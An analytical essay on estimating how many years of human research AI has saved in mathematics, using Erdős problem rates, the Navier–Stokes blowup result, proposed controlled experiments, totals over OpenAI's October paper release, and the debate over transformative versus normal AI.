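Even when nobody has recorded how many hours people spent on a problem, we can look at how fast they solved similar problems without AI. Medical researchers and economists call those similar problems a comparison group. Suppose AI solves 30 of 100 open problems this year, and last year people working without AI solved 5 of 100 similar ones. If nothing else has changed, people without AI would have solved about 5 of this year's problems too. If they kept solving 5% of the remaining problems each year, they would have needed about 14 years to solve half.

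The years before AI could solve any open problems are a better comparison group than the problems AI hasn't attempted. Unattempted problems are now hard to identify, because anyone with a subscription can give an AI an open problem. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) points out that we can't expect to learn how many people have tried this on Erdős's problems, or which ones they chose. Even a problem that no AI has attempted is a poor comparison if mathematicians have stopped working on it because they expect AI to solve it soon.

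### The Erdős list before and after AI

Bloom's list of Erdős problems is the best available source because it is large and has a public history. He launched the site in 2023 with a couple of hundred problems, and it had nearly 1,000 by August 2025. On September 1, 2026, Epoch AI counted 1,217, with 652 unsolved.

Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on the list went from "open" to "solved", according to Quanta Magazine. AI probably had little to do with these changes. Some people saw the list as a possible test for AI in early 2025, but efforts to use AI on it grew sharply only towards the end of that year.

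The 111 changes took 20 months, which is about 67 a year. Willems, in *Erdős problems in the AI era*, starts counting in September 2025, when the list had 640 unresolved problems. The human rate was therefore roughly

67 ÷ 640 ≈ 10% per open problem per year

The true rate could be higher, because the list was still growing and the average number of open problems was presumably below 640. If the average was 450, the rate was 15%.

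Willems counts 177 more problems resolved from September 2025 to October 17, 2026. That is about 13 a month, up from between five and six before, and amounts to about 25% of the open problems per year. The pace was very uneven, with 28 changes in January 2026 and three in June. The dates are those of database updates, and only one change appears between September 9 and October 17, although OpenAI released its 722 papers on October 6. The 25% therefore leaves out most of what AI had done by then.

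The number of unresolved problems hardly changed over the same period, from 640 to 645, because the list gained 229 problems. In between, on February 2, Huschenbeth (2026) counted 685 in a discussion among Lean users. To measure progress, we must follow a fixed set of problems, as *FrontierMath Erdős* does with its 68.

If the earlier pace had continued, we would expect about 75 changes in Willems's period instead of 177. We can't tell how many of the other 100 or so were due to AI, because his data don't show which solutions used it. The amount of human work also changed. Alon and Tao both stepped back from these problems, so people might have solved more than 75 without AI.

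### Older solutions and the website's own effect

Some of the 111 changes only recorded someone finding or checking an older proof, so they don't measure how fast people were solving open problems in 2024 and 2025. Quanta gives no number for these, but nine of the 13 problems that Google DeepMind's team cleared up with Gemini had forgotten solutions. If the same share applied to the 111 changes, about 34 would be new solutions. The share of old proofs among the 111 could easily be lower, since an AI that searches the literature is especially good at finding them.

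The site also drew attention to the problems. Bloom writes in *FrontierMath Erdős* that many of the Erdős problems AI solved were obscure and that mathematicians had forgotten them until the site made them popular. Nobody has measured this effect. The last column below removes it, assuming that the site doubled the rate at which people solved the problems.

| Share of the 111 changes that only recorded older solutions | Human rate per open problem | Median wait | Median wait without the site |
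|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10% a year | 7 years | 13 years |
| half | 5% a year | 13 years | 27 years |
| nine in 13 | 3% a year | 22 years | 43 years |

For calendar delay, the column that keeps the site's effect is usually the right one, because Bloom's site would have existed even if AI had never learned to prove theorems. (ChatGPT did write the code for it, but he could surely have found a programmer.)

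Other influences are harder to put in a table. Bloom added a comment section in August 2025, just as the comparison period ended, and it helped strangers work together, so people might have solved problems faster in 2026 even without AI. On the other hand, AI had already encouraged some human work before it could solve any of the problems. Van Doorn took six months off his job in 2024 to do mathematics, partly because he saw how capable language models were becoming and wanted to finish his projects while he was still better than they were. A newly published list also gives people a backlog of easy problems, and the rate of solutions should fall once they have solved those.

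Even the lowest rate with the site, 3% a year, is several times the 0.6% to 1% that survival curves give for famous conjectures. This makes sense if many Erdős problems are easier and just needed someone to look at them. A median wait of 7 to 22 years is a reasonable starting estimate for an ordinary Erdős problem. It is probably too short for the unit distance problem and two others that AI solved, which Bloom names as famous problems with numerous papers and partial results.

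### The Navier–Stokes result

Sometimes people and an AI work on the same question at almost the same time, and the gap between them might show how soon people would have solved it without the AI. The best-documented case is the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The problem is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down in a blowup, where the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. The official rules allow an outside force to act on the fluid if the force is smooth.

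Two people working without AI developed the approach that led to the solution. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed it in his 2021 dissertation under Diego Córdoba. They built an infinite sequence of flows, each well behaved, that blow up when added together. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction. But adding the flows made the outside force too rough to meet the prize's conditions.

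Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Alpöge then took up this approach with the help of AI. Their work and OpenAI's overlapped, and the participants disagree about parts of what happened. The dates below come from Buckmaster's public statement and OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
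| Until August | Buckmaster and Alpöge make slow progress for most of a year, using Claude and OpenAI's Codex | Buckmaster |
| August 15 | They obtain a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force | Buckmaster |
| August 22 | They verify the proof in Lean | Buckmaster |
| September 1 | OpenAI hears rumours that somebody has solved two of the prize problems, and starts its agents on all the open ones | OpenAI |
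| September 3 | Buckmaster emails a mathematician at OpenAI about the rumour | Buckmaster |
| September 5 | After about 88 hours, the agents find a Navier–Stokes blowup with a smooth force | OpenAI |
| September 6 | The two sides talk and learn what the other has proved | both |
| September 7–8 | Buckmaster and Alpöge publish just before midnight, and OpenAI about 12 hours later | Quanta Magazine |

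Buckmaster and Alpöge had an unverified proof for a somewhat easier version of Navier–Stokes, not the problem OpenAI solved, so OpenAI's lead over them can't be put at a few days. *Finite-time blowup*, a post on the mathematics blog Quomodocumque, reports Tao's view that their method did not seem far, in principle, from Navier–Stokes itself. eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026), a collection of posts from the time, includes one by the investor Alex Gerko, who argues that the same result was a few months away on ordinary hardware. If so, OpenAI advanced the date by months at most, but that is its lead over other people who use AI, not over people who work without it.

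The two efforts were not independent, since OpenAI began because of a rumour about the other team. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) compares this with computer security, where hearing that a bug exists can be enough for somebody to set AI agents to find it. The rumour was wrong, and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says he was surprised to learn that the pair had solved the Euler problem and not Navier–Stokes, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI heard that the original rumour was that Claude had proved Navier–Stokes flows always stay smooth, which is the opposite of the truth. So the rumour may have given OpenAI a reason to try, but not the right answer to aim for. OpenAI asked some groups of agents for a proof and others for a disproof. It moved its agents to Navier–Stokes after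 nearly 100 of them had found an Euler blowup with no outside force in about 50 hours.

Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on the drafts he and Alpöge had put into Codex. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It first wrote that it could not rule out some benefit from anonymised usage data. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) reports that the company later ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts of the previous two months. That period includes the August breakthrough but not the whole project, which lasted almost a year.

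The work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa gives a better baseline without AI than that of either team. They had proved Euler blowup with a rough force by 2023, and about three years later nobody had made the force smooth without AI. If the chance of doing so had been 50% each year, three years without success would happen only one time in eight, compared with about half the time if the chance had been 20%. An average wait of one or two years therefore looks too short, while five or ten years fits what happened. Navier–Stokes itself would presumably have taken longer, but still much less than the roughly 90 years the problem had been open, because the method was only five years old.

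Within three hours of Buckmaster's announcement, a group at the California Institute of Technology also announced an Euler result without an outside force. The group used a neural network to find an approximate blowup. Tao noted that they had not yet rigorously proved that the blowup is stable, and that doing so might take enormous effort. Three groups announced Euler results within about a day, which suggests that the problem was ready to be solved, but all three used AI, so better tools may explain the timing.

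### Proving a theorem again after an AI

*Even more on AI and math*, a blog post by a computer scientist, describes a smaller case in which one person worked on a problem both before and after an AI solved it. The author posed two open problems in 2015, after working on them without success, and suggested them to various people over the years. In 2026 the author's colleague Ryan O'Donnell gave one of them to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and suggested that it first try to prove the problem NP-hard, which roughly means that probably no fast method for solving it exists. ChatGPT found a proof on the first attempt, in nearly an hour.

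The proof was more than seven pages long, and the author struggled to see the idea behind it despite working in that research area. Proving the theorem again from scratch seemed easier, and the author found a two-page proof of a slightly stronger result.

The author already knew which way the answer went, so this does not necessarily show that the problem was within easy reach. Knowing the answer would save about half the work for somebody who had thought both answers equally likely. The author also had a new reason to finish, and perhaps some intuition from reading the AI's proof. In the post, the author doesn't give the number of hours, only saying that the work took "quite a while" and caused delays on other things. Still, 11 years had passed before anybody spent that time successfully.

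The author's other problem was still open and could have served as a comparison. If the author had spent as many hours on it, also without success, that would have been weak evidence that the solved problem would have stayed open without the AI's answer.

### Simultaneous discovery

Long before AI, sociologists asked how soon somebody else would have made a given discovery. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), listed 148 inventions and discoveries, such as calculus, that two or more people had made independently. They concluded that such advances depend more on the state of knowledge than on any one person. Robert Merton and Elinor Barber later examined 264 such cases. The discoveries were within a year of each other in 20% of the cases, within two years in another 18%, and ten or more years apart in 34%.

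Mathematicians conjectured the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer among larger numbers, about a century before Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin each proved it in 1896. Even though the problem had been open for so long, mathematicians would have waited only months longer at most if Hadamard hadn't found his proof.

Such lists leave out every discovery that only one person made, so they don't directly show how often someone else would have made a discovery if its discoverer had not. But Merton's figures can be used to make a rough estimate. He and Barber counted 179 discoveries with two discoverers, 51 with three and 17 with four. If every discovery had the same average number m of independent discoverers, and they arrived by chance, the number would follow a Poisson distribution, with m/3 times as many triples as pairs and m/4 times as many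 quadruples as triples. The first ratio gives m ≈ 0.85, which would mean a 57% chance that someone else would have made the discovery without a given discoverer. The second gives m ≈ 1.3. We would expect a rise like this if some discoveries were much easier to reach than others. In that case, discoveries with a single discoverer are more common than the simple calculation implies, and 57% is too high for many of them.

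Publication also hides cases where a second, independent discovery would have taken a long time. Merton argued that many apparently single discoveries would have been multiple if other scientists had not stopped when they heard the news. Suppose everybody hears about each of 100 discoveries within a year. For 50 of them, a second person has a 40% chance of making the same discovery in that year, and for the other 50 the chance is 1%. We would observe about 20 simultaneous discoveries, nearly all from the first group and all less than a year apart. Judging from those 20, we would conclude that a second discoverer always follows soon after the first, which is badly wrong for the second group.

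Simultaneous discovery is therefore good evidence about the problem where it happens, if the two efforts were independent. It doesn't help much with the unit distance problem, because no one else had presented a solution before OpenAI's announcement.

### Experiments that would do better

*FrontierMath Erdős* quotes Tao as saying that the evidence on what AI can do in mathematics has mostly "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". Experiments could provide a much better comparison group than history does.

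In the simplest design, researchers would choose open problems at random and keep AI away from them for some years, while people kept working on them as usual. The sample would have to be large, because people solve few problems in any year. We would need about 25 human solutions to estimate the human rate to within about 20%.

| Human rate per problem | Problems needed for 25 solutions in five years |
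|---|---|
| 10% a year | 64 |
| 3% a year | 180 |
| 0.6% a year | 846 |

Nobody appears to have run such an experiment. Tao came close to proposing one in September 2026, when he wrote, in a post that eChai Ventures reproduces, that it might become necessary to declare some classes of problems off-limits to automated solvers. He wanted to preserve the problems' value to mathematics, but they would also be a control group if somebody chose them at random. The rule would be hard to enforce, because one person with a good model could break it in an evening.

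Withholding problems measures how fast people solve open problems in general, including many that AI could not have solved. To learn how long people would have needed for the problems AI solved, a company would have to let its AI try open problems and then seal a random half of its solutions. OpenAI counted about 234 of its October problems as fully solved. If it had sealed 117 of those proofs for five years, we would expect people to solve about 16 of the problems at a rate of 3% a year, or about six at 1%. OpenAI could have published a digital fingerprint of each proof to show when it had the proof without revealing the content.

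Sealing solutions would mainly harm people who spend years on a problem that a company has secretly solved. If each sealed problem received 0.1 person-years of attention annually, mathematicians would spend nearly 60 person-years on 117 of them over the five years. That is hard to justify unless the mathematicians have agreed to it. A company could announce that some unnamed problems on a long list have sealed solutions, and promise full credit to whoever publishes first, but the announcement would encourage rivals to search for solutions, as the Navier–Stokes rumour did. A five-year delay in pure mathematics does little harm to anybody else, but sealing the design of a useful drug to measure human progress would be indefensible.

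A faster version would pay new experts to work on the sealed problems. If two experts spent three months on each of 20 problems, the work would take ten person-years and cost about $2 million at $200,000 per person-year. According to Quanta Magazine, Bubeck estimates that the computing for Navier–Stokes cost several million dollars, so an AI company could afford such a study. If the experts solved ten of the 20 problems, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. If they solved 40 of 80, at a cost of $8 million, the range would narrow to about 40% to 60%. Unsolved problems would give only lower bounds on the time needed.

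No company seems to have withheld AI solutions to open problems from mathematicians to see how long they would take to solve them. First Proof did the reverse by withholding human proofs from AI systems. This shows that mathematicians can keep proofs secret for a short time, but they had already solved the problems by then.

A third design would randomly assign experts to work with or without AI and have both groups log their hours, including time spent on failed ideas. The more AI helps, the fewer solutions the study needs. If AI makes people ten times as fast, three solutions in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference, but if it only doubles their speed, each group would need about 33. If an unaided solution takes two person-years, the group without AI would need six person-years in the first case and about 66 in the second.

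METR ran a trial of this kind on software in 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. The AI tools they used are now long out of date, but the developers' mistake is a good reason to log hours instead of asking people afterwards. Nobody appears to have published a similar trial on open mathematical problems.

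## Adding up research time over hundreds of solved problems

We would learn more about AI from a total for everything it has solved than from an estimate for any single problem, and some errors in the single estimates might cancel out. OpenAI's October release is the best place to start, because the company published how many problems it tried as well as how many it solved. The release's 722 papers cover 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems tried, so counting papers instead of problems would make the total nearly twice as large as it should be.

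Leech and colleagues report that the model solved special cases of about 100 problems, in addition to the roughly 234 that OpenAI counts as fully solved. So the model fully or partly solved about 9% of the problems it tried, and fully solved about 6%. If it solved only a special case of a problem, the total should include only the research time for that case, which may take a small fraction of the work.

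Several figures have changed since October 6. OpenAI withdrew three papers on October 7, leaving 719. Leech and colleagues counted 14 other proofs that had needed repairs by October 10. On that date, 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof, and OpenAI has promised to add more as it obtains them.

Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that the computing for the average result cost $100 to $1,000. Most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). At least one of the most important results, a theorem about the Riemann zeta function, came from a different procedure and probably took much more computing.

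### Why a total needs a denominator

The 4,000 problems are the full set the AI attempted. Most announcements don't give this total. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) describes announced AI solutions as "a numerator without a denominator", because companies publicise successes and not failures. For example, OpenAI announced ten results in August without saying how many problems it had tried. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, passed on a rumour that the number was about 500, which would mean a success rate of 2%. Nobody has confirmed this, and we can't estimate the number from other releases, because success rates vary so much between lists of problems. Leech and colleagues cite a rate of 45% for an earlier OpenAI announcement, about five times the October rate.

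A total of human research time includes only solved problems, but the failures help us judge how hard those problems are likely to have been. Suppose the 4,000 problems would take people an average of ten person-years each, with many short problems and a few long ones (an exponential distribution). If AI solved 234 of them at random, people would have needed about 2,340 person-years to solve the same ones. If it solved the 234 that people would find easiest, those would take less than four months each on average, for a total of about 70 person-years.

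Solving the same number of problems from a shorter list would be more impressive. If AI had tried 468 such problems and solved the easier half, the total would be about 720 person-years. But the First Proof results showed that AI doesn't solve problems strictly in the order people would, so the real total for the longer list would be between 70 and 2,340 person-years. We couldn't calculate even that range without knowing how many problems AI had tried.

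*FrontierMath Erdős* avoids the problem by fixing its list of 68 conjectures in advance. Five AI models each got one attempt per conjecture to prove or disprove it in Lean, with limits of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%, and the other four solved none.

At $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate, one solution costs roughly $10,000 on average. The two successful attempts cost $218 and $247, so counting only those would make solutions look about 40 times cheaper than they were. With only two successes, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 10%, which puts the expected cost of a solution between about $3,000 and $80,000. GPT-6 Astra disproved another of the conjectures for $405, but this didn't count because it was over the limit.

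Adamczewski and Bloom also ran a less systematic series of attempts with larger budgets, which brought the number of solved conjectures to five. One of the five was a question from 1931 about how large a set's members must be if all its subsets have different sums. Erdős called it "perhaps my first serious problem". All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or over $44,000 per solved conjecture. Of the other 63 conjectures, 56 had two to five completed attempts each, and all 172 attempts failed. A list of successes would show five difficult problems but leave out the 63 that the same model didn't solve.

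The October costs need the same correction. If each of the 4,000 attempts cost as much as a successful one, the whole effort cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 per fully solved problem. Failed attempts may well cost more than successful ones, because a model that finds a proof can stop early.

Even the number of successes can depend on what is counted. *FrontierMath Erdős* describes an earlier AI agent that worked on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. Those nine statements belonged to seven problems, only four of which the agent had unambiguously solved.

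### Adding up the years problems stood open

The simplest way to get a total is to add up the number of years each solved problem had been open. Herbst (2026) writes in the November 30 newsletter *167 Years, Then a Week* that AI answered or claimed to answer "twenty-six thousand years of waiting" in nineteen months. Five hundred problems that had each been open for 52 years would give the same total.

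But those would be 26,000 problem-years, which could all fall within the same 52 calendar years. A mathematician who holds on to five unsolved problems for ten years adds 50 problem-years to the total, but can't have spent more than ten person-years on them and may have spent only a week.

The sum could also be far too low. If two people at a time worked full time on the 500 problems over the 52 years, they would have done 104 person-years of work, but a thousand people at a time would have done 52,000.

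The survey by Jin and colleagues of AI use in mathematics papers lists the 50 oldest problems that authors reported fully resolving with substantive help from AI. The problems' ages in 2026 add up to 2,718 years, although only 113 calendar years have passed since the date of the oldest, because on average about 24 of them were open at the same time.

Some of those years shouldn't be in the sum. The Ramanujan–Nagell theorem adds 113 years, even though Nagell proved it in 1948. Grothendieck's vanishing theorem adds 49 because the table dates it to 1977, twenty years after Grothendieck proved it. The sum-product conjecture appears twice, which adds another 50. Without these years, the sum is 2,506. The table also includes Borsuk's problem, from 1933, but Jeff Kahn and Gil Kalai disproved the original conjecture in 1993. The new AI result presumably answers a narrower question, which may be much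 more recent.

Other entries are correct but overlap mathematically. Jean-Pierre Demailly's 1982 conjecture includes Gregory Chudnovsky's 1981 conjecture as a special case, so proving Demailly's also proves Chudnovsky's. One paper proves both, yet together they add 89 years to the sum.

The oldest problems are also unusual. Most of the survey's dated records, which include some problems that are still open, are quite recent:

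| When someone posed the problem | Records | Share of dated records |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1990 | 68 | 21% |
| 1990–1999 | 24 | 7% |
| 2000–2025 | 201 | 61% |
| 2026 | 36 | 11% |

The 50 oldest resolved problems have an average age of 54 years. Applying that average to all 510 problems in the survey that authors reported resolving would give nearly 28,000 years, which is surely far too many. The undated problems may be younger than the dated ones, since authors have more reason to mention the date of a question with a long history.

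### A better total for ten invented problems

We have to start from person-years to estimate research effort. Suppose AI has solved ten problems, A to J, and experts have estimated how much work people would have needed to solve each one on its own.

| Problem | Person-years each | Person-years together |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.5 | 1 |
| C, D and E | 1 | 3 |
| F, G and H | 4 | 12 |
| I | 14 | 14 |
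| J | 70 | 70 |
| All ten | | 100 |

If the estimates are right and the problems have nothing to do with each other, people would have needed 100 person-years.

Suppose only four mathematicians have the right training, and they work full time on these ten problems. The problems take 100 person-years of research in any order, so the four would finish after 25 years if the work splits neatly between them. The average calendar delay per problem would be 4.4 years if they worked from easiest to hardest, but 23 years if they started with the hardest.

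Experts who forecast each problem separately can easily miss this. If every forecast assumes that all four people will work on that problem immediately, the forecasts average only 2.5 years. That average is impossible, because the same four people would have to work on ten problems at once. Four people can do only 20 person-years of work in five years, so AI can't save these mathematicians more than that in the first five years, however much effort its solutions would have taken to reproduce.

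*A shared method.* Suppose that F, G and H can all be solved with the same new idea, and that three of the four person-years for each problem go into finding it. People need to find the idea only once, so the three problems take 6 person-years (three to find the idea and one more for each problem) instead of 12. The total falls from 100 to 94.

The seven problems in *FrontierMath Erdős* about Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum, could overlap in a similar way. Adamczewski and Bloom say that a single new insight might be enough to solve all seven, though they would find that very surprising. If each problem needed 20 person-years on its own and 18 of those went into the same insight, all seven would take 32 person-years instead of 140. This reduction applies only if people would have found the shared insight, and they might instead have solved the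 seven problems in seven different ways.

The estimate for one problem may include work already counted for another. Suppose the proof of J uses the theorem that solves I, and the expert's 70 person-years for J include the 14 needed to prove I. Adding the two estimates counts those 14 years twice. Counting them once lowers the total from 94 to 80.

Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, solved in October, is to determine whether some algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. According to Leech and colleagues, the 62-page proof depends on two other new results from the same release. An estimate of the effort that starts from the mathematics known in September would have to include the work on both results, so a total that also counts them separately would count that work twice.

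The zeta-function theorem from October overlaps with a later result. The zeros that matter for the Riemann hypothesis lie in a strip of complex numbers whose real parts are between 0 and 1. OpenAI's model proved that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November showed that their real parts are all exactly 1/2. The November result therefore implies the October one. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari as saying that nobody had imagined proving the weaker theorem without also proving the hypothesis. If humans would have proved the two together, the October theorem adds almost no research time to a total that already includes the Riemann hypothesis.

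Dependence can also make a total larger. Suppose the expert estimated only one person-year for E because E follows easily from J, and that solving E without J would take 15 person-years. One person-year is right in a total for all ten problems, because that total already includes the work on J. But if we leave J out, perhaps because we doubt that people would ever have solved it, the other nine problems take 38 person-years instead of the 24 we would get by just removing J from the list.

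| What we count | Research effort | Time for four people |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate estimates | 100 person-years | 25 years |
| The method for F, G and H only once | 94 person-years | 23.5 years |
| The work on I only once as well | 80 person-years | 20 years |
| The nine problems other than J, with E solved another way | 38 person-years | 9.5 years |

Errors spread through the same connections. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that all three papers failed because of one sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper, and the other two relied on a construction from that paper. In the invented example, a mistake in the solution of I would also invalidate the solution of J, and the total would lose 70 of its 80 person-years. A total for ten unrelated solutions with the same chance of error would be much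 less likely to lose so much at once.

### A few hard problems can dominate the total

Problem J accounts for 70 of the original 100 person-years, so most of the uncertainty in the total comes from J. If J's estimate is off by up to a factor of three in either direction, the total could be anywhere from 53 to 240 person-years. If the other nine estimates were all off by up to a factor of three in the same direction, the total would stay between 80 and 160, and in practice their errors would probably partly cancel.

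Larger collections have the same difficulty. Suppose that a typical problem among the 234 fully solved in October would take one person-year, and that about two-thirds would take between 0.1 and 10 person-years. If the estimates follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities that vary by large factors, the average is about 14 person-years and the total is about 3,300. The hardest two or three problems, about 1% of them, would account for about half of the total.

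That total depends heavily on how much the times vary between problems. If two-thirds of the problems would take between a fifth of a person-year and five person-years, the average falls to 3.7 and the total to about 850, although the typical problem still takes one person-year. It would be hard to tell these two cases apart by asking experts about a random sample of 20 problems, because the sample would probably include none of the hardest few. It would be better to study each of the problems likely to be hardest and sample the rest. The search for the hardest could start with the 90 proofs in the October release that, according to Leech and colleagues, concern problems on an AI-compiled list of the 500 most important open problems. Importance isn't the same as difficulty, but a problem with a large effect on the total is more likely to be on that list than off it.

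The problems' ages vary much less than the effort needed to solve them, which hides how unequal the problems are. Few are more than a century old, and the oldest in the survey's table of the 50 oldest resolved problems contributes only 4% of the 2,718 years. The effort may range from a month of work for one problem to a thousand person-years for another.

A total also depends on which solutions someone counts. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), an essay from December 2, refers to "dozens" of open problems solved in the previous few months by AI or by people with heavy AI assistance. OpenAI's October release alone had about 234 full solutions, so djbinder presumably has better-known problems in mind. The two counts differ a lot, but the research effort they represent might not if the dozens include the hardest problems.

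The estimate for a problem that people solved with AI assistance should also subtract the time they spent on it. If a team would have needed ten person-years without AI and spent one with it, AI saved nine. The essay also points out that mathematics is cumulative. The effort people would need for each new problem therefore depends on what AI has already solved. In the invented example, E would have taken people 15 person-years before anyone solved J and only one afterwards, so AI's solution to E could count as 15 person-years or one, depending on which problem AI solved first.

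## What the estimates say about whether AI is transformative or mundane

Even an exact total of the research time AI has saved would not settle whether AI is transformative. Two people can agree that mathematicians would have needed decades to match OpenAI's October results and still disagree about how much those results matter. Some of the disagreement is about what "transformative" means.

### What would count as transformative

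Holden Karnofsky defined transformative AI in 2016 as AI that causes a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, which is easier to check than Karnofsky's definition.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold the best-known version of the opposite view, but they don't deny that AI could be transformative. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they describe electricity and the internet as both transformative and "normal". In slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan writes that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades". Thompson (2026) stresses in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that the two never called AI boring or unimportant.

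The industrial revolution took most of a century, so a technology could meet Karnofsky's definition of transformative and still be normal in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. Because a technology that produced a century of progress in a decade would not be normal in that sense, the two sides disagree mainly about speed.

This is why an AI proving a great theorem doesn't refute the normal technology view. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that some readers adopted their view in 2025 because GPT-5 had disappointed them. By the same reasoning, one brilliant model is little evidence against it. They would be wrong if AI's effects spread through science and the economy within a few years.

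Kapoor and colleagues (2025) wrote *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* with people who wrote AI 2027, a well-known scenario in which AI soon overtakes humanity. Although the two groups disagree about how fast AI will change the world, they agreed that it would probably reach the top scores on existing benchmarks by 2028 and still fail at some routine real-world tasks through at least 2029.

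### The compression argument

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what would have happened if the last hundred years of developments had all happened in the decade after 1925. People would have walked on the Moon by mid-1929. About 200 days would have separated the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. But people could not have thought or negotiated any faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the century at its normal pace with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

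They expect something like this because AI's capacity for research is growing much faster than humanity's. Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year. The computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and each unit of it does about ten times as much work as the year before, so the amount of AI labour grows about 25-fold a year.

Suppose AI now does 1% as much research as people do, and its research effort grows 25-fold each year. After one year it does 25% as much as people do today, and total research effort has grown by less than a third. After two years it does more than six times as much, and the total has grown almost sixfold since the year before. An observer would see a useful tool in the first year and something much more like an explosion in the second.

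Research effort has diminishing returns because the easy discoveries come first, but growth this fast could make up for even steeply diminishing returns. If each doubling of effort made progress only 50% faster, progress ten times as fast would take about 50 times the effort. If effort grew 25-fold a year, it would reach that level little more than a year after AI matched human researchers.

The argument assumes that AI can replace researchers in all the work that matters, and that the growth continues. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't expect every field to speed up equally. In March 2025 they predicted that fields where researchers can work by pure reasoning, such as mathematics, would speed up more than fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. This prediction has held up well so far.

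We could measure the compression in mathematics by counterfactual research time. In October, OpenAI's model fully solved about 234 problems, and the average result took it roughly three hours. People would have needed between seven and 23 years to solve half of those problems at the human rates estimated earlier for Erdős problems, or about 70 years at the 1% a year typical of famous conjectures.

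At most, these figures show that AI has sped up one kind of mathematical work, proving and disproving statements that people had already written down, by a very large factor. They don't show that mathematics as a whole has jumped 23 years ahead, because by 2049 mathematicians would also have produced new definitions, theories and questions, and the October release contains only part of that.

### Why the same results can look ordinary

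Nobody experiences the years that AI saves. The economist Joshua Gans thought that October 6, the day of the release, was probably the biggest day of scientific advancement in history. The next day he looked for the release on the front page of the *New York Times*, but the only AI news there was an item about legal liability from the week before (Gans 2026, *OpenAI drops a bomb on maths*).

The release also looks small if we only count papers. Jin and colleagues found 32,944 new mathematics papers on one preprint site in less than six months, or about 190 a day. OpenAI's 722 papers equal about four days' worth at that rate. This comparison understates the release's importance, because most papers don't settle a known open problem, but it explains how a mathematician in an unaffected field could have an ordinary week.

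People also tend to find a problem easier once someone has solved it, as the experiments on hindsight bias would predict. Similarly, they tend to change what counts as real mathematics. Understanding AI quotes a 2014 book by Jordan Ellenberg, who wrote that "once your laptop can do it, it's not mathematics anymore". Ellenberg expected mathematicians to relabel whatever machines took over as "computation". Yu Deng, who won a Fields Medal alongside Tsimerman, still expects this to work, with AI handling the technical details and mathematicians redefining what the technical details are. Tsimerman is not reassured, because he has seen the standard change too often. People said that AI could talk but would never do mathematics, and then that it could do contest problems but would never do research.

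In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI solved one of the million-dollar Millennium Problems. After AI solved one, some people named a harder task. Aaronson calls this shifting of the threshold a "neverending shell game".

Raising the standard is sometimes justified. Many people once thought that beating the world chess champion would require something like general intelligence, then in 1997 a program that could only play chess beat him. They were right to conclude that chess had been a poor test. But someone who raises the standard after every success should eventually have to name a test in advance and accept the result.

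The explanations can also be checked together, even where nobody can check them individually. An expert may well be right that people were about five years from solving a particular problem. But if the average wait for all 234 had been five years, people would have been solving about 20% of such problems a year. Before AI became involved, the rate on Bloom's list was between 3% and 10%.

### When age looks like effort

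Enthusiasts make the opposite mistake of overstating how much human research AI has replaced. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists the 167-year-old Riemann hypothesis alongside combinatorial conjectures that a 16-year-old solved by running AI from a laptop. The title is accurate only if people spent centuries working on these problems.

The Riemann hypothesis surely received a great deal of work, but not from the start. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes Bernhard Riemann's 1859 remark that he had put aside the search for a proof after "some fleeting vain attempts" because he didn't need one for his immediate purpose.

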